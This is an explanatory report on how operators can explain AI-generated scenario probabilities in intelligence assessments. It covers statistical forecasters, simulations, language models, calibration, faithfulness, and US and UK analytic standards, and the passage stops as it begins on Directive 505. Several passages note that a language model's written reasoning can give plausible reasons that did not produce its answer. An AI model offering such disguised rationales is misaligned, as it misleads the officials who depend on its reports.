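# Explaining the scenario probabilities of AI systems used in intelligence analysis

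## What these systems do and what explaining a probability means

An intelligence assessment is a judgment about a foreign situation or a threat that government analysts write for officials who must make a decision. Many contain forecasts, and some give the probability of a future event such as a coup or the collapse of a ceasefire. Analysts have long reached these probabilities by weighing the evidence and debating it with colleagues, but computer systems can now produce them too. A scenario probability is the probability such a system assigns to a described event, or course of events, happening within a stated time. Anyone who passes the number on to a minister or a general may have to explain it, and how well they can do so depends a good deal on the kind of system that produced it.

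### Who writes assessments and who acts on them

British practice separates analysis from assessment. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, the government body that usually writes the UK's national assessments, likens analysis to finding the pieces of a jigsaw and fitting them together, and assessment to understanding the overall picture even with some pieces missing. The organisation's staff draw on secret intelligence, open material such as news reports, and the knowledge of outside experts. Senior officials from across government then meet as the Joint Intelligence Committee to review and endorse each assessment, which informs the Prime Minister, the National Security Council and senior policy makers.

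In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies. Its National Intelligence Council produces the National Intelligence Estimates. ODNI's *Who We Are* describes the Council as a bridge between the intelligence and policy communities. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* ranks the estimates as the most formal strategic analysis the agencies produce, and quotes a participant who calls them "considered judgments as to the likely course of events" rather than predictions. Scenarios are already familiar in this work. ODNI lists, for example, a 2023 estimate on how North Korea might use its nuclear weapons as leverage through 2030. The president and key cabinet members also get a shorter daily summary, the President's Daily Brief.

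*AI and expertise*, written for a CIA journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers cannot recruit sources or photograph missile sites themselves, so they rely on an intelligence service to gather information and make sense of it. An analyst who uses an AI system then delegates part of that sense-making to the system.

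The operator and the decision-maker have very different views of the same probability. The operator is the analyst or technician who runs the system and must answer for its output. The decision-maker is the official who acts on the assessment and usually never sees the system. The Cipher Brief gives the traditional description of intelligence work as a cycle of collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination, in which several stages separate the two.

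### Three kinds of system

In an invented example, a system reports a 27% chance that state A will blockade state B's main port within 90 days. An operator has to decide whether to put that figure in an assessment, and a decision-maker who reads the assessment has to decide whether to send fuel to B while the port is still open. At least three kinds of system could have produced the 27%.

One type of system is a statistical model trained on past events. Its developers collect earlier cases, describe each with measured variables, and fit an equation that separates the cases where the event followed from those where it did not. The CIA funded a well-documented example, which the Council on Foreign Relations traces to a 1994 US government project now called the Political Instability Task Force. The project tries to anticipate serious instability within states two years ahead.

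In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, working for that task force, studied about 7,500 country-years (one country in one year) between 1955 and 2003. They found 141 episodes of instability, which began in only 1.9% of country-years. They matched each of the 117 onsets with usable data to three countries in the same region that had stayed stable, and compared conditions two years before the onset. Their model needed only four variables, the strongest of which was the type of political regime. It ranked countries by score, and the cutoff the researchers chose classified over 80% of cases correctly.

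A flagged country's probability of instability can be far lower than the model's 80% accuracy. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the same 80% held for 1,000 ordinary country-years. About 19 of them would precede an onset, and the model would flag about 15 of those. It would also flag about 196 of the 981 that stayed stable. A flagged country would then have roughly a 7% chance of instability, compared with an average of about 2%.

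Other statistical systems publish probabilities directly. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts deaths in armed conflict each month for 1 to 36 months ahead. According to PRIO, it also gives the probability that a conflict will pass a set threshold, for every country and every square of 55 by 55 km in Africa and the Middle East. *Predicted Probability of State-based Deadly Violence* describes a regional version for the United Nations commission ESCWA, which forecasts the probability of at least 25 deaths in a country in one month from fighting that involves a state. The historical data start in 1989, according to ESCWA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. PRIO reported that VIEWS projected the highest battle deaths for 2026 in Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria. Some newer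 forecasters in this family, such as HydraNet, the subject of *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), are neural networks, which learn far more weights than a four-variable equation has.

A simulation instead derives a probability from repeated runs. Its builders write rules for how a situation can develop from day to day, such as how likely state A's navy is to put to sea after a border incident. The program draws a random number to decide what happens at each uncertain point, so each run gives one possible future. Repeating this with new random numbers to produce many possible futures is called scenario generation. If state A blockades the port in 2,700 of 10,000 runs, the sampled frequency is 27%.

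More runs reduce the sampling error in that frequency. The 95% margin of error around 27% is about 9 percentage points either way with 100 independent runs and about 0.9 points with 10,000. But if the rule about A's navy is wrong, more runs won't correct it.

The third possibility is a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An operator can ask it for the chance of a blockade, and the model writes "27%". This is a stated probability. The model generates it as text, like the rest of the answer, and there may be no count or equation behind it. The operator can also have the model write 1,000 separate accounts of the next 90 days and count those that contain a blockade. This gives a sampled frequency, as a simulation does, but nobody wrote the rules for how events follow one another. The two figures may differ. Many language models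 also produce written reasoning, which is text before or alongside the answer that reads like a record of how the model reached it.

Operators can combine these kinds of system. For example, a language model might turn thousands of news reports into the variables for a statistical model, and the operator would then have to explain both.

### What is publicly known about agency use

In a speech in Washington on 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), reported from the event, described such public disclosure as rare.

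Accounts of the machine-generated report differ on how much of the work the machine did. OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*, which reproduces the opening of a news report, uses the phrase "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* attributes the same description to Politico. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the claim in its title. But the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the nonprofit that hosted the speech, called the report "AI-assisted" in its own summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. The difference matters to anyone who would have to defend such a report, and none of these accounts gives the report's subject or describes how it was checked. The claim that AI generated a report is well supported, but it is less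 certain that no person contributed to it.

The 300 projects covered areas such as data processing and translation, according to The Decoder. Ellis also described planned AI "coworkers" that would help draft key judgments, the headline conclusions of an assessment, where a probability would normally appear. He said they would not think for the analysts. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, Defense One reported. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026) promised "smart risks" and corrections along the way, and added that "only people can decide which path to follow". Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, wanted analysts to experiment broadly without exposing unrefined outputs to policymakers, as SCSP recorded. Under that arrangement, the operator has to judge whether an output is ready.

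The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has talked mainly about using AI to handle large volumes of data. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that analysts would probably soon use AI to evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than present methods, which can take days or weeks. ExecutiveGov reported that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said a human would always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' outputs. He was talking about compliance with the law, though, and an output can be lawful even if nobody can explain it. Intelligence agencies are preparing to use more AI. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of June 2026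 that ordered agencies to speed up AI procurement, and an NSA reorganisation that includes a new AI center and should be complete in January 2027.

Much of this extends older work. The Aspen Institute (2024) described the CIA's use of AI to sort, translate and transcribe material. Fortune (2024) reported that a contractor searched unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking well before the boom in generative AI. According to that report, the search found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious activity, compared with human-only analysis.

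An analyst can investigate a suspicious company to see whether the suspicion holds, but can't yet check a forecast of a blockade because it concerns the future. None of these officials described a system that assigns probabilities to possible futures, and secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether the agencies rely on one. Most of the National Intelligence Council's work is classified. Most of the daily briefs are also classified, even those from many years ago, according to *What is the PDB?*, a page on the US intelligence community's website. The instability task force issued reports on its research but had a low profile, which the Council on Foreign Relations attributed largely to the task force's connection with the CIA. This report therefore has to use published models and academic experiments in place of the systems that agencies run.

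### Five questions about one number

A decision-maker who asks how the system reached 27% could be asking any of five questions. The answers in this table are invented, for a case in which a statistical model produced the figure.

| Question | Invented answer in the port case |
|---|---|
| Which data went in? | Ship positions, satellite counts of A's warships in harbour and a record of past naval disputes, all up to last Sunday |
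| Which assumptions did people make? | A blockade means armed ships turning merchant vessels back for at least 48 hours, and disputes before 1960 are no guide to A |
| What computation took place inside the model? | The model multiplied each input by a fixed weight, added the results and converted the total into a probability |
| Why this number and not another? | The figure was 12% last month, and A's recall of naval reservists accounts for most of the rise |
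| Why should anyone believe it? | Past events to which the system gave about 27% happened about that often |

An operator can learn a lot about a forecast from its input data alone. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares VIEWS with another model, ShapeFinder, on the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast looked like a slightly blurred map of the previous year's deaths, which were its input. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares of the map and ShapeFinder in 8, while the actual number of such squares was 7. This is a single example from a paper about a competing method, so it is weak evidence about VIEWS in general. But it does show that an operator who had looked only at the input could have warned the reader that the forecast would closely follow the previous year's deaths.

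Assumptions are choices that developers must make because the data do not determine them. Goldstone and colleagues defined a civil war as a conflict with at least 1,000 deaths in total, at a rate of at least 100 a year, and counted two crises in one country less than five years apart as a single episode. Other thresholds would have given them a different list of events to learn from. In the port case, a developer who also counted the harassment of merchant ships as a blockade could get a probability well above 27% from the same data.

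A small model's computation is easier to follow than a large one's. A patient reader could work through a four-variable equation with a pocket calculator. A large language model computes its answer using billions of learned numbers, none of which is labelled "naval reservists" or anything similar, and a complete printout of the arithmetic would be useless to the operator.

People who ask why the probability is 27% are comparing it with another number, and they don't all have the same number in mind. One official wonders why it isn't 5%, as in an ordinary quarter, and needs to know what raised it. Another has watched A's threats on television, wonders why it isn't above 50%, and needs to know what kept it down. A list of inputs doesn't show which factors raised the probability or which lowered it.

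Whether to believe the number is a partly separate question. A model can follow its rules exactly and be wrong about the world, so an operator may answer the other four questions in full and still have no good reason to trust the result. A long record of accurate forecasts, however, gives some reason to rely on a system even if nobody can follow how it works. The decision is harder when a statistical forecast and an expert judgment disagree. A separate report by Goldstone addresses decision-makers in this position, who often lack a sound way to choose between the two or reconcile them.

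### Explanation, interpretability, faithfulness and calibration

An explanation is an account of what produced a particular output, given to a person who needs it, so what it should include depends on that person. In the port case, the operator may need the weights and the date of the last satellite pass, while the decision-maker needs to know that the probability rose because of the recall of reservists, which only one source reported.

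Interpretability means the methods for finding out how a model computes its outputs, and how far those methods succeed. People often use "interpretability" and "explanation" as synonyms, but it helps to distinguish them. For example, a researcher may discover how a language model represents place names in general, which is a result in interpretability but doesn't explain the 27% probability until someone connects it to that output.

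An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the output, and an explanation can sound plausible without being faithful. Suppose a language model gives a probability of 27%, and its written reasoning is based mostly on the recall of reservists. The operator removes every mention of reservists from the input and reruns the model several times, and the answer stays at 27%. The recall is a reason a good analyst might give, but it probably did not produce the number.

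Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% chance occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so whether state A blockades the port within the 90 days cannot show whether the 27% was right. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without any insight. For example, giving every country a 1.9% chance of new instability in every year from 1955 to 2003 would have matched the overall rate recorded by Goldstone and colleagues almost perfectly, but it would not have helped a policymaker decide which country to watch.

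## Deciding whether an explanation should be required

An intelligence agency could accept any system whose probabilities have matched past events, or it could reject every probability that its staff cannot explain. Most published debate about this choice concerns medicine and criminal justice. It applies only partly to intelligence, because a government may face one blockade in a generation, while a hospital treats thousands of similar patients a year.

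### Finding errors before the outcome is known

One argument for requiring an explanation rests on timing:

1. Officials have to act on a forecast before anyone knows whether the event will happen.
2. Until then, people can find an error only by examining how the system reached its number.
3. Therefore the operator should be able to account for the number before officials act on it.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network that analysed X-rays. Its developers noticed that it was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine. A model like this can do well in tests and then become much less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment.

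In the invented port case, the system might count one news story about A's naval reservists and twelve reprints of it as thirteen separate reports. An operator who can trace the 27% to its sources could find this mistake in an afternoon. Waiting 90 days for the outcome would not reveal it, because one outcome can't show whether a probability was right.

The best objection to requiring an explanation comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, because experience had shown that it did. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, but clinical trials later showed that this theory was false. An agency that valued explanations over testing could similarly choose a system with a plausible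 explanation over one with better forecasts.

But a trial needs outcomes, and intelligence agencies often lack them. This is an argument for explanation in its own right:

1. A record of past forecasts justifies trust only if it contains enough outcomes of the kind the system is now forecasting.
2. Wars, coups and blockades are rare, so a new system may run for years without building up such a record.
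3. Therefore officials need some other ground for trusting forecasts of these events, and an account of how the system reached them could supply part of it.

Goldstone and colleagues, for example, counted only about three episodes of instability a year worldwide. An agency could instead score the system on thousands of more common events, such as protests and border incidents, and have a record within months. That record would be useful, but it would be weaker evidence about blockades, which may have different causes. An explanation alone is not enough either, since the system's assumptions may be wrong. A good record can therefore justify using an unexplained system for frequent events, but for rare ones officials need both the explanation and whatever record exists.

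### Answering for a judgment

A minister who sends fuel to B may later have to defend the decision in parliament. Martin's description of intelligence as delegation applies here, since a minister who delegates a judgment still has to answer for acting on it. The argument runs as follows:

1. An official who acts on an assessment has to answer for the decision.
2. Nobody can properly answer for a judgment that they had no chance to contest, and people can contest a judgment only if they know the grounds for it.
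3. Therefore someone must be able to tell the official what grounds the system's probability has.

Courts follow a similar principle. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) point out that nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing the basis for it. Their widely cited objection to demanding more of machines is that people do not meet the standard either. Judges give reasons, but the reasons may conceal motives that the judges barely know about, and appeal courts can review many discretionary decisions only within narrow limits. Zerilli and colleagues therefore see a double standard in proposals to allow an AI system only if people can inspect its inner workings.

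Psychologists have long had evidence that people misreport their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many experiments and concluded that people tend to explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by observing their own thinking. The explanations are right when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who believed they had chosen freely moved towards the view in the essay. When the researchers asked these participants what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. An analyst whose estimated probability of a blockade has risen from 12% to 27% could likewise be sure that it was always about 25%.

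*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptical reading of Nisbett and Wilson confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. Even if people can observe that process in themselves, an official who questions an analyst usually wants to know the causes. People also seem to overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions, and Bonezzi and colleagues think this is why algorithms bother them more than human decision-makers do (reported in Young, 2022).

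In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill answers the objection by arguing that the hidden processes in human decisions are much the same from person to person and change slowly, while AI systems differ widely and change fast. He does not deny that human thinking is opaque. In intelligence work, an experienced reviewer may know that analysts tend to give too much weight to the latest event, and can correct for it. The same reviewer may have no idea what errors a model installed last spring makes. Hill's main example, an AI that destroys humanity, is very different from a port forecast, but the point about unfamiliar errors does not depend on it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, in two kinds of situation.

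Hill warns that an AI system can offer plausible reasons that disguise how it really reached its decision. Even empty reasons can persuade people. Zerilli and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added "because I have to make copies". A requirement that any plausible explanation could satisfy would therefore be of little use, so an agency should ask for an explanation that faithfully describes the system's real process.

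Zerilli and colleagues reach a more moderate conclusion than the phrase "double standard" suggests. They support a right to an explanation, and they think the level of transparency required should depend on the stakes of a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. For example, they expect more transparency from an official who can deploy the armed forces than from one whose decisions matter less. On that view, an agency that makes an operator explain a system's 27% probability should require an equally full explanation from an analyst who arrives at the same figure from experience.

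### Past patterns and deliberate deception

A model can be accurate for a reason that its users are about to remove. Researchers once trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it ranked patients with asthma as being at lower risk than the general population. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A doctor who took the low score as a reason to send them home would have put them in danger. The same problem can arise in forecasting:

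1. A model learns patterns from past events, and a pattern may hold only because of something people did at the time.
2. Officials use forecasts to decide what to do, and their actions may change the conditions behind the pattern.
3. Therefore the operator should know which patterns a probability depends on before officials act on it.

Suppose A has recalled its reservists many times but blockades seldom followed, because an ally of B always sent warships. A model trained on those cases could give a low probability of a blockade. If officials then advised the ally to keep its ships at home, that estimate would no longer apply.

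Defenders of unexplained models can reply that a forecast can be useful without identifying causes. The low scores for asthma patients correctly predicted what would happen under the usual care, and the mistake would be to use them for something else. On this view, an agency should test a system for one use and restrict it to that use. Some decisions in the port case support this reply. An official deciding whether to send fuel to B needs an accurate probability more than a cause, because fuel already in B's tanks will help during a blockade whatever causes it. Persuading A to send its reservists home is different, because it works only if recalling them helps to cause a blockade.

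The restriction is hard to enforce, however, because officials who read an assessment may use it for a decision that nobody foresaw. An explanation would show them what the number depends on, but if they learn that the recall of reservists was the main factor, they may mistake a statistical association for a cause.

Patients do not usually try to fool a hospital's model, but a state may well try to fool an intelligence agency:

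1. An adversary can stage or hide the activity that a system uses as input.
2. Past accuracy gives little protection, because the adversary may start deceiving only when it has the most to gain.
3. Therefore the operator should know which inputs a probability depends on, so that someone can check whether they are genuine.

For example, State A could have planted the single report about its reservists. An operator who knows how much the 27% depends on that report can ask for a second source.

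An explanation could also help the adversary. If A obtained a document that listed the signals behind the 27%, it would know what to fake. Rudin doubts the general claim that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. She thinks a system that people can game was probably badly designed, because raising a credit score, for example, should require becoming a better borrower. This argument is weaker for intelligence, because a state that hides its warships has not become more peaceful. However, the agency need not publish the explanation. The operator can give it to officials who already handle secret sources. It could still leak, but the risk is no greater than the one agencies accept when they describe a human source.

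### What the explanation is for, and what it costs

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability is a single problem. She argues that the term has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve those aims. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of the paper, repeats her comparison with a person who, when asked for their reasons, describes how their neurons are firing. Krishnan does not say that people should abandon the concept.

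The needs in the port case differ, as she would expect. The operator needs a log of the inputs to find the thirteen copies of one story, while a counterintelligence officer needs to know who supplied the most influential report. An agency could therefore drop the word "explainable" from its rules and list the questions that an operator must be able to answer. Reviewers could then check whether the operator had answered them. Interpretability research would still be needed, because nobody can tell which report was the most influential without finding out how the model used the reports.

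Meeting a requirement to explain an AI system's probabilities takes time. CIA Director Ratcliffe said in June 2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to emerging technology, because none exists. Before he became director, the agency took as long as 24 months to acquire new technology and at least nine more to assess its security, and by then the technology was out of date. The agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months.

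Delay would do harm in the port case too. A three-week explanation would take almost a quarter of the 90 days, and officials would still have to decide about the fuel, even without an assessment. If the system forecasts better than the analysts, refusing to use it will also lead to some worse decisions. But the delays Ratcliffe described came from buying technology and checking its security. An agency can buy a system quickly and still limit what officials may do with its output until someone has explained it.

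### Using only models that people can read

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants developers to build models simple enough for people to read, rather than build complex models and explain them afterwards. She points out that an explanation can't match a complex model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

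Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. If 1% of the entries are wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. A program called CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to produce a much simpler model with similar error rates. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

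CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of adding a rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list can be a very hard computational problem, but CORELS solved it in under a minute for the Florida data.

A readable model also makes it easier to add information that the model lacks. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge. Judges have to add that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. An analyst in the port case might have a secret report that A's navy is short of fuel. With a readable model, the analyst can see whether the 27% already reflects the shortage and avoid counting it twice.

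Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. She also offers a weaker rule that would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are.

The main dispute is how often readable models are as accurate as black boxes. Rudin says the difference in accuracy is often small when the data are a table of meaningful variables, and she recalls a project on New York's electrical grid in which the algorithms differed by at most 1%. She had not met a high-stakes task that needed a complete black box, though she allowed that one might exist. Zerilli and colleagues say that deep neural networks tend to outperform the more readable methods. Much of what an intelligence agency collects is text, images and speech, and Rudin wrote before today's language models existed,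 so her evidence is strongest for systems like the four-variable instability model.

Her weaker rule makes sense even if she is wrong about accuracy, because it only requires comparing the models. There may be too few blockade outcomes to show which model is more accurate. In that case the operator has more reason to choose the readable one, since doing so gives up no proven accuracy.

### What practitioners wrote in 2026

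Some of the keenest supporters of numerical forecasts doubt that machines should make the judgments. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* was written by practitioners who build AI-based intelligence programmes, partly for commercial customers. They want analysts to record each judgment as it is made, including how reliable they consider a source and how much weight they give it. A system can then calculate probabilities from a large store of these records. When the outcomes are known, the practitioners score the forecasts and trace a mistake to a particular weighting.

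The system's developers do not let AI replace the analyst's judgment, because a model's explanation of its own reasoning does not reliably show why it reached a conclusion. They also worry about analysis that sounds authoritative but that nobody can hold to account. They claim only that their method makes accuracy measurable, not that it makes analysts more accurate, and they admit that they have not yet shown long-term results. Since they are describing their own system, independent results would be more persuasive.

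An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that analysts should be responsible for making the case to decision-makers for trusting an AI tool. The writer wants the existing rules on sources and methods to cover the data that went into the AI, the prompts analysts used and their reasons for choosing a particular model. These records would help a reviewer repeat the work, but they wouldn't show how a language model arrived at 27%. Like Ratcliffe, the writer favours adopting AI. The writer also warns that late analysis is useless, and that decision-makers may turn to private companies if the agencies do not modernise.

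The Cipher Brief also lists an article that recommends managing generative AI like a human source, which can be useful and fast but is sometimes wrong. The comparison fits the case for tested records, because a case officer cannot see into a source's mind and has to judge the source by what they could have known and how their earlier reports turned out.

### Matching the requirement to the decision

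Blackman's review of the medical debate found a compelling case against black-box systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation. A system that only advises leaves a person time to question its output. This difference may soon matter more in defence, because revised Pentagon principles would reportedly allow AI to initiate action while humans monitor it, whereas at present humans take the first step (Insurance Journal, 2026).

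An agency could therefore ask for more explanation when the stakes are higher, when officials cannot reverse the decision, and when there are few past outcomes to test the system against. The table applies these criteria to three invented uses of the 27%.

| Use of the number | Stakes and reversibility | Past outcomes | What the operator should provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule extra satellite passes over A's harbour | Low, and staff can change the schedule the next day | Many, because each pass shows whether ships have moved | The input data and the system's record on ship movements |
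| Send fuel to B | Moderate, because B can store or resell fuel it does not need | Few blockades, but more frequent naval incidents | The main factors behind the number, their sources, and the probability without the report on reservists |
| Send warships to escort merchant vessels | High, because the escort could provoke A | Almost none | A faithful explanation that an independent reviewer has tested, and a separate assessment by analysts |

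The need for an explanation also depends on how close the probability is to the point where the decision would change. Suppose sending the fuel costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of losses in a blockade. Sending it is worthwhile on average if the probability of a blockade is above 10%. The official would send the fuel at 27% or at 15%, so even a large error might not change the decision. If the fuel cost $25 million, the threshold would be 25%, and an error of three percentage points could reverse the decision. The operator would then have much more reason to examine how the system reached 27%.

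If nobody can explain the number well enough to justify an escort, the agency can leave it out of the assessment and still treat it as a reason for analysts to look again at A's navy. In an emergency, such as A's warships leaving harbour tonight, there may be no time for that. An official may then reasonably want the number anyway, and the operator should say that nobody has yet explained it.

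## What the rules for intelligence analysis ask for

US rules for intelligence analysis set standards for the finished assessment, but do not directly require anyone to explain how an AI system computed a probability. An operator who puts the 27% into an assessment has to meet those standards, whatever kind of system produced the number. A second set of rules covers the AI systems and deals mostly with testing, auditing and responsibility. Britain also has common standards for assessments and its own scale for putting probabilities into words.

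### Nine standards for a finished assessment

The main US rule is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft standards" for how an assessment should present its evidence and reasoning. Seven of them apply directly to a probability from a machine. The entries in the right-hand column are invented for the port case.

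| Standard | What the assessment should do | What the operator could write |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and methods | Describe the quality of the sources, data and methodologies | A statistical model produced the estimate from data up to last Sunday, and only one source reported the recall of reservists |
| Uncertainty | Give the likelihood, the analyst's confidence and the causes of uncertainty | A blockade is unlikely. Confidence is low because cloud has hidden the harbour for a week |
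| Information and assumptions | Separate what sources reported from what analysts assume | A source reported the recall. The model assumes that A will behave as it did in past disputes |
| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations and outcomes | A may have called up the reservists for an exercise |
| Argument | Support the judgment and admit contrary evidence | A's navy is reportedly short of fuel, which counts against a blockade |
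| Change | Explain how the judgment differs from earlier ones | The estimate was 12% last month, and the recall accounts for most of the rise |
| Accuracy | State the likelihood, timing and nature of the event clearly | Armed ships would turn merchant vessels back for at least 48 hours, starting within 90 days |

The remaining two standards call for relevance to the reader and for useful charts or maps. Most of the wording uses "should" rather than "must", and agencies apply the standards to suit each assessment's purpose and deadline. Each agency also has to run a programme to review its assessments against the standards.

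An operator can't meet some of these standards without knowing a lot about the system. For example, the standard on change calls for an explanation of how new information or different reasoning led to the new judgment. If a language model gave 12% one month and 27% the next, the recall of reservists might be the cause, but the supplier might also have replaced the model in between. To find out, the operator would have to run both months' reports through the same version. The standard on assumptions calls for an account of what would follow if an assumption proved wrong, which means changing the assumption and running the model again.

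Directive 203 requires coherent reasoning in support of a judgment, but it does not require that this reasoning produced the probability. This gap matters more with machines than with people. An operator could take a probability of 27% from a system that nobody understands, write three sensible paragraphs about naval reservists to support it, and satisfy a reviewer. Human analysts can also rationalise, but a reviewer can at least question them about a judgment they made themselves.

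Evaluators can also use the standards to grade AI systems. Harvard's Belfer Center tested AI against them in 2024, but models have changed so much since then that the test is now of historical interest.

### Naming the sources that mattered

Directive 206, dated January 2015 in the list in FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, sets the sourcing rules. Directive 203 requires analysts to use Directive 206's source descriptors. These cover factors such as a source's accuracy, age, access, motives and expertise, and whether an adversary may be using it to deceive. ODNI also strongly encourages a "source summary statement", a short passage that weighs the source base as a whole and explains which sources matter most to the key judgments.

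That last item is close to a demand for an explanation. The operator has to find out how much each important source affected the number, so a list of everything the system read would not be enough. But the rule only encourages the statement, so an operator who can't write one has not broken the rule.

Federal News Network reported that ODNI signed a further standard on 2 December 2024 for citing public and commercial data, including services powered by AI. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data, AI Services Guidelines* reports that the document lists the growing usefulness of AI as one reason for an update. A citation such as "Commercial forecasting service, accessed 3 November" would show readers where the operator got the 27%, but not the evidence behind it.

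### Putting 27% into words

Directive 203 requires assessments to express probabilities using one of two fixed sets of seven terms. Britain's equivalent is the Probability Yardstick, whose ranges are approximate.

| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
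| **Unlikely, or improbable** | **20–45%** | **Unlikely** | **25–35%** |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

A 27% chance is "unlikely" on both the American and British scales, but the term covers 25 percentage points on the American scale and 10 on the British one. The system's estimate could more than double, from 21% to 44%, and still be "unlikely" on the American scale. The British scale has gaps between its terms, so an analyst with an estimate of 22% or 37% has to choose a neighbouring term.

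The width of the band can affect a decision. In the earlier fuel example, a blockade would cause $100 million of losses that a shipment of fuel could prevent. If the blockade is "unlikely" in the American sense, the shipment would save between $20 million and $45 million on average. If the fuel costs $25 million, an official who sees only the word can't tell whether to send it. In the British sense, the average saving is between $25 million and $35 million, which at least covers the cost. If the fuel costs $10 million, it is worth sending at any probability in either band, although many readers would take "unlikely" as a reason to do nothing.

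Directive 203 does not forbid an analyst to print the number beside the word, and in this case the official needs the number. But a precise figure can mislead. If a simulation is run only 100 times, the margin of error around 27% extends from about 18% to 36%, which includes part of the "very unlikely" band, so the operator should also give the range.

The British scale and the Common Analytical Standards, which apply to assessments across government, come from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. Both originated in two inquiries connected with the Iraq war. Lord Butler's review in 2004 found that the government's public dossier on Iraq's weapons had not made clear enough how limited the intelligence was. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented its judgments about the threat with unjustified certainty. A shared vocabulary makes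 it harder for a doubtful judgment to become a firm one as it passes from analysts to ministers.

US analysts must also keep likelihood separate from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how well supported the analyst thinks the judgment is. ODNI bars analysts from putting the two in the same sentence because readers confuse them. For example, "We have high confidence that a blockade is unlikely" breaks the rule, but giving the likelihood and the confidence level in separate sentences does not.

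This distinction can confuse an operator, because many AI systems attach a "confidence score" to their outputs. Such a score is usually the model's own probability for its answer, so it expresses likelihood. In the directive, "confidence" means the analyst's confidence, which may rest on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. An operator who can't follow the system's logic loses the first of these grounds. The directive's list doesn't include a long record of accurate forecasts, but the word "may" leaves room for one. Such a record will seldom exist for an event as rare as a blockade, and "low confidence" will often be the honest choice.

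### What Directive 505 adds for AI

The agencies' general policy on AI is Directive 505, which Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed on 17 January 2025. The current text, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes an amendment reflecting presidential orders ending diversity programmes. The directive defines AI broadly as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition probably covers statistical models and simulations as well as language models.

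Several of its requirements affect the operator in the port case:

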